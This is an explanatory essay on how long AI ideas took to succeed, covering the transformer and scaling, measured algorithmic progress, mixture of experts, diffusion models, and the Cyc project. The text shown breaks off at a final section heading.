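The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test using BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. That was more than two points above any earlier result, including those from several models combined. Google's LSTM system had scored 24.17 with a single model. *Attention Is All You Need* reported that a transformer could set a new record after as little as twelve hours of training on eight graphics chips.

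"Attention Is All You Need" appeared in June 2017, nine months after the paper on Google's LSTM translator, and Łukasz Kaiser was an author of both. Products changed more slowly than research. In 2020 Google Translate read the source text with a transformer but still wrote the translation with a recurrent network, because the recurrent network was faster.

### From the transformer to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained its first GPT language model, a transformer with 117 million weights, in 2018. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. GPT-3 could translate, do simple arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. Yet its release met "remarkably little interest from researchers", according to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay called GPT-3's design "magnificently obsolete" because it dated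 from early 2018.

GPT-3 differed from earlier transformers mainly in size. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (3,640 petaflop/s-days), more than 13,000 times as many as for the larger of the two main 2017 transformers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that 57% of the improvement in next-word prediction between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 came from more weights, 36% from more training text and only 7% from better algorithms.

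This took three years partly because laboratories had little reason to believe that a very large language model would be worth the money. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 had taken about half as much compute as GPT-3. A rich laboratory could therefore have paid for a very large language model that year, although it would have had to write the software to spread one over many chips. Even the essay's author, an enthusiast for scale, had suspected that returns would start to diminish before 100 billion weights. OpenAI spent its money in steps, as each GPT model provided evidence that a bigger one would be better.

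Most of the work over the next two and a half years went into making such models useful to ordinary people. Wu and his colleagues had already tried reinforcement learning on Google's translator in 2016, with the BLEU score as the reward. The score rose, but human raters saw no improvement. OpenAI instead based the reward on human rankings (see the previous section), and on November 30, 2022, it released a model trained this way as ChatGPT, on a free chat page. This training probably could not have come much sooner. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that training on human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

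### Measuring how much better a method is

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. If an LSTM needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a given accuracy and a transformer needs 10¹⁸, the gain is 8. Ho and his co-authors cite a 2017 transformer that matched a 2014 neural translator on English-to-French with 61 times less compute.

They used this measure to estimate the overall progress of language-model algorithms. From the results of about 230 models on three collections of text, they calculated that the compute needed for a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. They called this extrapolation naive and noted that they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

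Their central estimate for the transformer was a 7.2-fold gain, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 45.7. If the gain was about 7, other improvements would have to supply a factor of about 3,000. It is hard to see what those could have been, since GPT-3 in 2020 had much the same design as a transformer from 2018.

### The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the missing improvements. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

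| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer, not after it | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for updating the weights (AdamW) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode word positions | 1.44× |
| A newer curve for the units | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for shrinking the step size | Less than 1.05× |

Each change gave less than a factor of two on its own. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a combined factor of 3.55, but reversing all four at once lost only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and his co-authors compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much better the modern engine is.

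They then compared transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million weights with LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same web text and tuned the step size separately for each type.

The loss in these experiments measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. With a loss of 5.3, a model is as unsure as if it were choosing at random among 200 tokens. With a loss of 4.4, it is choosing among about 80. To get down to 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To get down to 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. (Some commentaries still quote 6.3 and 26, from an earlier version of the paper.)

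The gap widens because extra compute helps the transformer more. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the team put that part at 1.9. The rest followed a simple rule for each type of network:

avoidable loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and A and α are constants fitted to the results. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore cut the transformer's avoidable loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%, and the difference builds up with every further tenfold increase. An improvement whose gain grows with compute in this way is scale-dependent. The four later changes to the transformer were not noticeably scale-dependent, because the version without them had almost the same exponent, 0.089.

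A second scale-dependent improvement is a better split of compute between model size and training text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised spending most of any increase on size. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times more compute would use about 29 times more weights and 3.5 times more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, by a factor of ten each, and tested this on a model called Chinchilla. The formulas give similar results at the scale of Kaplan's experiments but diverge for larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs were huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

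Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so they measured each one's share by its logarithm. (In a total gain of 1,000 made up of 100 times 10, for example, the 100 accounts for two thirds.)

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
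| From Kaplan's formula to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the others they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The result is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 that Ho and his co-authors estimated, and better data or many small improvements could explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20.

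This changes what the eight-month halving time means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a thought experiment in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method counts that growth as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though no algorithm has changed since the switch.

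### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Ho, whose own figure was in question, finds the argument for scale-dependence persuasive but calls this extrapolation heroic.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change estimates extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Better tuning of LSTMs might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The team measured the growth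 from 7.9 to 29 directly, so it is good evidence, but 352 and 3,360 are only rough estimates.

The 88% is also a share of only the improvements they counted, and they did not test better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. On a set of fairly easy tests, better data gave a gain of 12 and better models a gain of 3.7. Their models were also small, and they warn that this may hide gains that depend on scale. Still, the modest gains they found from six years of changes to the transformer support the view that most of the progress did not come from a long series of later inventions.

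### Why a better idea can look ordinary

A researcher who can run only small experiments may see little reason to prefer a method whose advantage depends on scale. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer meet at around 10¹³ FLOP if they are extended downwards. A workstation in 1997 could do roughly 100 million operations per second, so such a run would have taken a little over a day. This calculation is very rough, because the curves come from runs at least 1,000 times larger, but it suggests that someone who had thought of the transformer in 1997 could have compared it fairly with the LSTM, found no advantage and dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2017 the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute then in use.

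The miniature vision transformer that disappointed Karpathy in his replication fits this pattern. Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. According to Epoch AI's article, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

A strong idea is hard to miss at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. If so, some ideas may take longer to become useful partly because their advantage is at first too small to notice, and more compute can make it noticeable without any change to the idea.

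### The four dates for the LSTM and the transformer

| Stage | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| First stated | 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's article | 2017, Vaswani and colleagues' paper |
| First shown to work | 1997, on artificial sequences | 2017, the same paper |
| First ahead of its rivals on a task people cared about | 2013, speech recognition | 2017, translation |
| In wide use | 2015 to 2016, in Google's speech and translation services | By 2019 among language researchers; from late 2022 among the public, in ChatGPT |

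The LSTM took 16 years from its first description to its first lead over other methods. The lag is 12 years if the 2009 handwriting competitions count, and 19 years for translation alone. The transformer took less than a year, or three years counting from the attention mechanism of 2014. It then took more than five years to reach the general public.

Unlike Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, the transformer's inventors had fast graphics chips, large collections of translated text and an accepted test, and they worked for a company that had just put a neural translator into service. They also designed their network to suit those chips. A forecaster in December 2016 who took the LSTM's 19-year path to Google Translate as typical would have expected the LSTM's successor to be decades away, but the transformer appeared six months later.

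## Mixture of experts and diffusion models

Unlike the transformer, mixtures of experts and diffusion models needed changes to their original designs before they became competitive. A mixture of experts is a network that contains many smaller networks and, in its modern form, runs only a few of them for each word. It dates from 1991, and the change that made it competitive came in 2017. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. It dates from 2015, and the corresponding change came in 2020.

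### The 1991 design

When one network learns several different tasks, weight changes that help with one can spoil another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, tried to prevent this by dividing the work among several small networks, the experts. A further network, the gate, receives the same input and decides how much to rely on each expert. The combined output is

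y = p₁o₁ + p₂o₂ + … + pₙoₙ

where oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is its weight. The gate gives each expert a score and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, with the same calculation that attention uses.

Earlier versions measured the error of the combined output, which kept the experts from specializing. If the right answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts give 12 and 4, the combined output is 8, so training raises both outputs even though 12 is already too high. Jacobs and colleagues instead measured each expert's error separately and averaged the errors using the gate's weights. Training then moves both outputs towards 10. It also shifts weight to the first expert, because its squared error of 4 is below the average of 20.

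They trained the design to tell four vowels apart using recordings of 50 speakers, then tested it on recordings of 25 others. Mixtures of four or eight experts got 90% of the test cases right. Ordinary networks of similar size were equally accurate but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. Only two or three experts in each mixture ended up contributing to its answers. The program still ran all of them on every input, but they were so small that skipping some would have saved almost no computation.

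### Running only a few experts

In an ordinary network, every weight takes part in every calculation, so a network that can store more also needs more computation to run. A mixture of experts can avoid this if the gate gives most experts a weight of exactly zero, because the computer can then skip them. Several groups proposed such schemes from 2013 onwards. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, were the first to get large gains from one. Hinton co-wrote both this paper and the 1991 one.

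Their gate keeps only the few highest scores. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the gate keeps two, the weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. One of their language models ran four of its 4,096 experts for each word. Its perplexity, the number of words it was in effect choosing among, was 24% lower than in models with the same amount of calculation but without the extra experts.

Shazeer and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier attempts partly on hardware. Graphics chips are efficient only when they apply the same weights to many examples at once. If 1,000 words each go to four of 4,096 experts, the average expert gets about one word, and the chip spends most of its time fetching weights. The team solved this by pooling the words from all its machines, so each expert had a large batch to process.

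A lack of data was another obstacle. Earlier experiments had used at most 600,000 images, too few to train billions of weights. When the 2017 team trained on about a billion words, the benefit of adding experts shrank above roughly a billion expert weights. With 100 billion words, adding experts kept helping up to 68 billion expert weights.

The gate also tends to pick the same few experts. An expert that does slightly better at the start gets more training, improves and is picked even more often. In one test, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. This wastes the other experts, and the chips that hold them sit idle while the busiest one finishes. Adding a penalty for uneven use to the training error cut the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times the average, and perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

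The new mixture-of-experts model scored 40.56 on BLEU in English-to-French translation, against 39.22 for Google's LSTM translator, with less than half the calculation per word. It was still built from LSTM layers. Five months later the transformer, which Noam Shazeer also helped invent, beat it on English-to-German by 28.4 to 26.03. Researchers then put expert layers into transformers.

### DeepSeek-V3

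In a transformer, the experts replace the small ordinary network that processes each token after attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes such a model in unusual detail. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, are active for any one token. In each expert layer, the gate selects eight experts for each token, and a shared part processes every token.

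Training a language model takes about six FLOP per active weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With all its weights active, it would have needed 18 times as much. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

The design's efficiency gain is less than 18-fold, because a model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would probably make better predictions. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with a compute-equivalent gain of about 2, a figure they took from other papers and did not test.

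The inactive weights also take up memory. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and moving tokens between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. Its engineers therefore ran the two at the same time and sent each token to at most four machines.

DeepSeek also found a better way to balance the load. A penalty for uneven use can make predictions worse if it is too strong, since training then has two goals. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score. Suppose two experts compete for the last place with scores of 0.62 and 0.60, and the first is overloaded. Lowering its bias to −0.03 brings it down to 0.59, so the token goes to the second. The bias affects only which experts the gate picks. How much each one counts in the output still depends on the original scores. (DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty as well, to prevent extreme imbalance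 within a single text.)

### Use in current models

Mixture of experts has become common among large models whose weights anyone can download. These models have grown from Mixtral, with about 47 billion weights, to Kimi K3, with nearly 900 experts per layer (Deng, 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*) and 2.8 trillion weights (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery*). The design is also common in somewhat smaller models. The open model Marin, which finished its main training in November 2026, uses eight of 384 experts at a time, plus two shared ones (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Alibaba uses the design in Qwen4-Max, whose weights are not public (Stegmüller, *Qwen4-Max*).

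| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Marin (2026) | 535 billion | 23 billion | 4.3% |
| Tencent Hy4-preview (2026) | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% |
| Qwen4-Max (2026) | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% |

Less is publicly known about the very best models. Google said in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, but OpenAI and Anthropic reveal little about the design of their main models. But the open models are not far behind. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer relative of K3, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December 2026.

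### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a real picture and adds random noise in small steps until the picture is unrecognizable. A neural network learns to reverse these steps. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

Diffusion models need small steps because pure noise contains no clue about which picture to produce. If a network trained to minimize squared error had to produce a picture in one step, it would do best by producing the average of all the training pictures, which is a blur. With many steps, rough shapes can emerge first, and each later step only has to make the picture slightly clearer.

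There is a shortcut for training, because the result of many small additions of noise can be calculated at once:

noisy pixel = √a × original pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a falls from almost 1 after the first step to almost 0 after the last. Suppose the original pixel is 0.8, a is 0.64 and the random noise is −0.5. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network correctly estimates the noise from the rest of the picture, the program can recover the original, since (0.34 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.8. If the network's estimate is −0.4, the program gets 0.725, which is slightly too dark.

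### From 2015 to 2020

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea from physics, where diffusion gradually destroys structure, as when ink spreads through water. Its models learned a spiral of points, 20-digit binary strings with a 1 in every fifth place, handwritten digits, and small colour photographs. One model filled in a missing square in a picture of tree bark, continuing a crack from the surrounding area.

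These results were respectable by the measures of the time. The method set a record on artificial images of overlapping circles, though such images had little practical use. On digits, it came slightly behind the generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 method that trains one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones. GANs dominated image generation for the next several years.

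Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) wrote in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion could produce high-quality images. They simplified the training in several ways. They fixed the amount of noise at each of 1,000 steps in advance, whereas the 2015 team had usually let training adjust it. Their network predicted the noise instead of the slightly cleaner picture from the step before. They also replaced a complicated error measure, derived from probability theory, with the plain squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

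They tested the last two changes separately on a standard set of small photographs. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| What the network predicts | Error measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The slightly cleaner picture | Full | 13.22 |
| The noise | Full | 13.51 |
| The slightly cleaner picture | Plain squared error | Training was unstable |
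| The noise | Plain squared error | 3.17 |

Neither change helped on its own, but together they cut the score by about three quarters. The full measure puts a lot of weight on removing the last traces of noise, which hardly affect how a picture looks. The plain measure gives more weight to noisier pictures, where the task is harder.

This is good evidence that an idea was missing, because the data and the basic network stayed the same. But the idea was not the only thing missing, because someone who had thought of the simpler training method in 2015 would have had a weaker network to try it on. The 2020 network used attention layers and a way of encoding the step number borrowed from the 2017 transformer, and it did better than several published GANs even with the full error measure.

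### Image generators reach the public

The score of 3.17 narrowly beat the best GAN's 3.26 on the same task, but a GAN that also received each picture's category did better, with 2.67. On larger pictures, Jonathan Ho and colleagues only matched an older GAN. A year later, OpenAI's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) showed a clearer lead for diffusion models.

Developers then made it possible to ask for a picture in words by training these models on pictures with captions and giving the network a numerical encoding of the caption as it removed the noise. In 2022 OpenAI released DALL·E 2, Midjourney opened its generator to the public, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card because it removed noise from a compressed version of the picture, with 1/48 as many numbers as the full one.

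This last stage depended more on data and money than on a new theory of diffusion. The training data included an enormous number of captioned pictures from the web, and Stability AI's chief executive said Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. A startup could afford that, but it was far more than most university groups could spend on one model.

By 2022 most diffusion models used the 2020 training method, according to *A Survey on Generative Diffusion Model* (2022). *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists its uses beyond pictures, including video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasting. A 2025 neuroscience paper, *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance*, described diffusion in passing as the state of the art for making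 images from text. Diffusion had a serious rival by then, since the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that March builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

Diffusion is harder to apply to text because a word can't be made slightly noisy. One solution is to hide words at random and train the network to restore them. The model can then fill in many words at once, which may make it faster than a model that writes them in order. The 2015 paper had a simple forerunner of this method, which randomly flipped digits in strings of zeros and ones. In 2025 the startup Inception Labs released a commercial diffusion model for text, Mercury, and Google showed an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion. Both worked and were fast, but that year's leading chatbots still wrote one token at a time.

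### The four dates for mixture of experts and diffusion

| Stage | Mixture of experts | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| First stated | 1991, Jacobs and colleagues' article | 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' paper |
| First shown to work | 1991, on vowels | 2015, on digits and small images |
| First ahead of its rivals on a task people cared about | 2017, language modelling and translation | 2021, image generation |
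| In wide use | 2024 to 2026, among developers of large open language models | 2022, among the public, in image generators |

Mixture of experts took 26 years to go from its first description to its first state-of-the-art result, and 33 years to reach DeepSeek-V3. One table of lags lists 20 years because it counts only to IBM's quiz-playing program Watson in 2011. Diffusion models took six years to reach their first state-of-the-art result and seven to reach the public.

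The longer lag depends on treating the 1991 and 2017 designs as one idea, although they had different purposes. Jacobs and his colleagues wanted to stop tasks from interfering with each other, while Shazeer's team wanted a bigger network for the same amount of calculation. If the idea is to save calculation by skipping most of the network, it dates from around 2013, in work that the 2017 team built on, and the lag to the first lead is only about four years.

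Keeping only the highest few scores is a simple change that a programmer could have made in 1991. It would have been little use without huge collections of text and clusters of fast chips, so a lack of data and hardware held back mixture of experts more than a missing idea did. The missing idea mattered more for diffusion. A forecaster in 2019 could have found the 2015 paper, but would have had little reason to expect that a simpler error measure would help put the method ahead of GANs within two years.

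## Cyc, an idea that waited and did not pay off

The previous sections cover only ideas that eventually succeeded, so the sample has survivorship bias. Cyc, which did not succeed, is a program that draws conclusions from millions of common-sense statements that people wrote by hand in a logical language. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 and worked on it until he died in 2023. He predicted more than once that Cyc would soon start learning on its own, but it never did.

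### Why Lenat wanted rules written by hand

The best-known symbolic AI programs of the early 1980s were expert systems, which applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem, such as diagnosing an infection, and failed badly outside it. Lenat often told the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argued that people cope with unfamiliar situations by falling back on general knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because every reader already knows them.

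Lenat thought a program would need some common sense before it could learn more by reading. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". To tell which kind of pen each sentence means, a reader has to know roughly how big boxes, writing pens and animal pens are. Lenat thought the only solution was to write around a million rules by hand, after which the program could learn the rest by reading and experiment.

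### One inference

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives a small example of how Cyc reasons. Cyc uses six rules to infer whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

| Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A person's daughter is one of their children | The girl is the person's child |
| People love their children | The person loves her |
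| Someone who sees an event knows who did what | The person knows that she is walking |
| A first step is a significant accomplishment | She has accomplished something significant |
| People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant | The person is happy |
| People smile when something makes them happy | The person is smiling |

In logical notation, the second rule is

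(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that every person x loves any y who is x's child. The inference engine, the part of the program that combines rules, starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It then derives new statements until two of them contradict each other, so the assumption must be false. The logic is valid, but the rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof.

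With millions of rules, there are too many combinations to search. Cyc originally had a general theorem prover to fall back on, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and around 2013 Lenat's company, Cycorp, switched it off. By 2023 Cyc relied on over 1,100 specialized reasoners. One of them stores every consequence of "is located in" ahead of time, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they avoided such laborious reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

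### The estimates and the result

The 1985 plan was to encode a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense its articles took for granted. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, that came to about 150 person-years. Lenat and his colleagues expected the work to take roughly a decade.

Even simple sentences turned out to be hard to encode. The team found six possible meanings for an article's statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, for example, or with the other parts of a grebe. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do.

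Lenat's estimate of how many rules Cyc needed also rose, from one million to two million and then to four. When an interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O*, from the 1990s, asked him why, he answered that "we drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and added that Cyc would need another 20 to 40 million items of general knowledge over the next decade.

| | 1985 plan | Achieved by 1995 | Achieved by 2023 |
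|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | About 150 person-years | About 100 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Content | 30,000 articles and the common sense behind them | About 1 million rules | Tens of millions of rules |

Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the final size at about 30 million statements and the cost at $200 million.

These totals allow a rough check on Lenat's theory, which implied that each rule would make the next one easier to add. The team averaged about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 from then until 2023. That 50% increase is far smaller than the theory implied, and part of it may have come from rules about particular customers' businesses, which are probably easier to write than rules about common sense.

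The number of rules is a crude measure, and Lenat called it a red herring. For example, one general rule, that two groups of living things do not overlap unless one contains the other, saved the team from writing something like a hundred million separate rules, such as one that no moose is a mouse. The labour figures do not have this problem. The project used about 13 times as much labour as planned, and Cyc still did not reach the stage where it could learn for itself.

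### What people used it for

Cyc did find paying customers. American defence and intelligence agencies funded much of the work in the 2000s, including a database of terrorist groups and attacks. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to explain why it chose each patient.

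In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for causes behind statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. According to Lenat and Marcus, it might connect a mutation to early osteoporosis through a chain of ten or more biological steps. Such a chain often implied something else researchers could check in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D.

These applications are useful but close to what ordinary expert systems and database software already did, and outsiders could not tell how much Cyc's common-sense knowledge contributed. Marcus himself had complained in 2015, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the approach, describes its reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm"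 and suggests this may be because the system was closed.

### Why it did not become generally intelligent

Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning mostly by reading in the mid-1990s, but this second stage of the plan never properly began. In 1995 he still had very high hopes for the next ten years, yet in 2023 people were still checking every rule by hand before adding it to Cyc. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc often lacked deep or broad enough knowledge, was often too slow, and handled English less well than ChatGPT.

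One explanation is that Cyc needed still more rules, or a better way of turning English into logic. Another is that much of what people know can't be put into explicit statements. Lenat and Marcus briefly allow for this when they say it may be impossible to express, even in English, what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

Later events count heavily against the project's premise. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle questions like the one about the pen. Language models that learned by predicting text now routinely answer such questions without having been given a list of pen sizes. Evidently a program can acquire much common sense from text without starting with any. Nobody could have shown this in 1984, because the necessary computers and text did not exist, so the premise was a reasonable guess at the time.

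### The defenders' case

Stephen Wolfram, who has spent decades on his own system for computing with knowledge, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), though he never managed to use it. In his last defence of Cyc, Lenat argued that it and language models had opposite weaknesses. Language models were fluent and broad but produced plausible statements that might be false, while Cyc could show every step of its reasoning and the source of every rule.

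He and Marcus therefore proposed combining the two. Cyc could check a language model's statements, or generate millions of obvious truths for it to train on. Few people write down that cats can breathe, for example, so a model might not learn it from ordinary text. A language model, in turn, could translate English into Cyc's logical language, supplying the rules that people had been writing by hand.

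Lenat and Marcus tried this last idea by having GPT-3 translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object and left out the person. They thought even a garbled draft might give Cyc a useful start. GPT-3 was already an old model in 2023, so its mistakes are a poor guide to whether the plan would work now.

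The best part of their case is the wish for reasoning that people can audit, and Cyc may yet prove useful in such a combination. But that would not vindicate the original 1984 plan, in which hand-written rules were supposed to make reading possible, because by 2023 Lenat was hoping that a neural network would do the reading for Cyc.

### Cyc and neural networks in 2008

An observer in the 1990s or 2000s did not know this outcome. In an introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Patrick Winston wrote that some researchers hoped neural networks would quickly overtake symbolic systems. That did not happen quickly. In 2008, Cyc was 24 years old and the *Nature* paper on backpropagation was 22. Both had eminent supporters. Minsky believed in Cyc, and Hinton and LeCun kept working on neural networks after most of their colleagues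 had given up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, remarked in 2008 that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. He was complaining about people who still presented them as a revolutionary new idea. He wrote of the 30 years of failure, "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." The remark now looks like a bad forecast because AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and other things he wrote at the time do show little faith in neural networks.

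He was right about that. He also believed that traditional symbolic AI would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. Both approaches had already had a long wait by 2008, so anyone who took a long wait as proof of failure, or as a sign that success was due, would have been wrong about one of them.

The four dates give a clearer picture. This is how they stood in 2008:

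| Stage | Networks trained with backpropagation | Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| First stated | 1970 | 1985 |
| First shown to work | 1986 | By 1995, in prototypes |
| First ahead of its rivals on a task people cared about | 1995 for reading cheques; not yet for photographs | No public evidence |
| In wide use | 1990s, in commercial character recognition | Not yet |

Cyc's prototypes could search for pictures by the meaning of their captions and spot errors such as a hiring date earlier than the employee's date of birth. The last two entries in Cyc's column are the same in 2026.

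### What could have told them apart

Anyone could look up how many handwritten digits a neural network misread and compare that with other methods' errors on the same images. Cycorp published no comparable scores, so outsiders had to rely largely on Lenat's word.

The two systems also improved in different ways. LeCun and his colleagues had attributed the improvement in their cheque reader partly to a bigger network and more training data, both of which would become cheaper as computers got faster and more documents went online. Cyc improved when skilled people wrote more rules, and their time did not get cheaper. Hiring more people could not speed the project up much, because Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

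Lenat's team had also set tests for itself. In 1985 a typical article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and the team expected this to fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. That would have been good evidence that common sense was finite and that the work would end. But within about five years the team had switched from encoding articles to writing down common sense directly, so the test apparently never produced a clear result. Another test was whether Cyc improved other AI programs connected to it. If it didn't, the 1985 paper suggested, Cyc might not be big enough yet. Believers in neural networks could also say their systems were still too small, but they could point to error rates that had already fallen as networks and datasets grew.

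This evidence favoured neural networks over Cyc, but less decisively than it seems in hindsight. Support vector machines also learned from data and did about as well on digits, and the standard translation systems of the 2000s learned from existing translations without neural networks. An observer in 2008 therefore had good reason to prefer learning from data to writing rules by hand, but much less reason to prefer neural networks to other learning methods. Success on a narrow task could also mislead, as TD-Gammon had shown in the 1990s. Even someone who picked neural networks could not have told from the digit scores that the breakthrough was four years away rather than twenty.

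## What the average lag shows and what it hides

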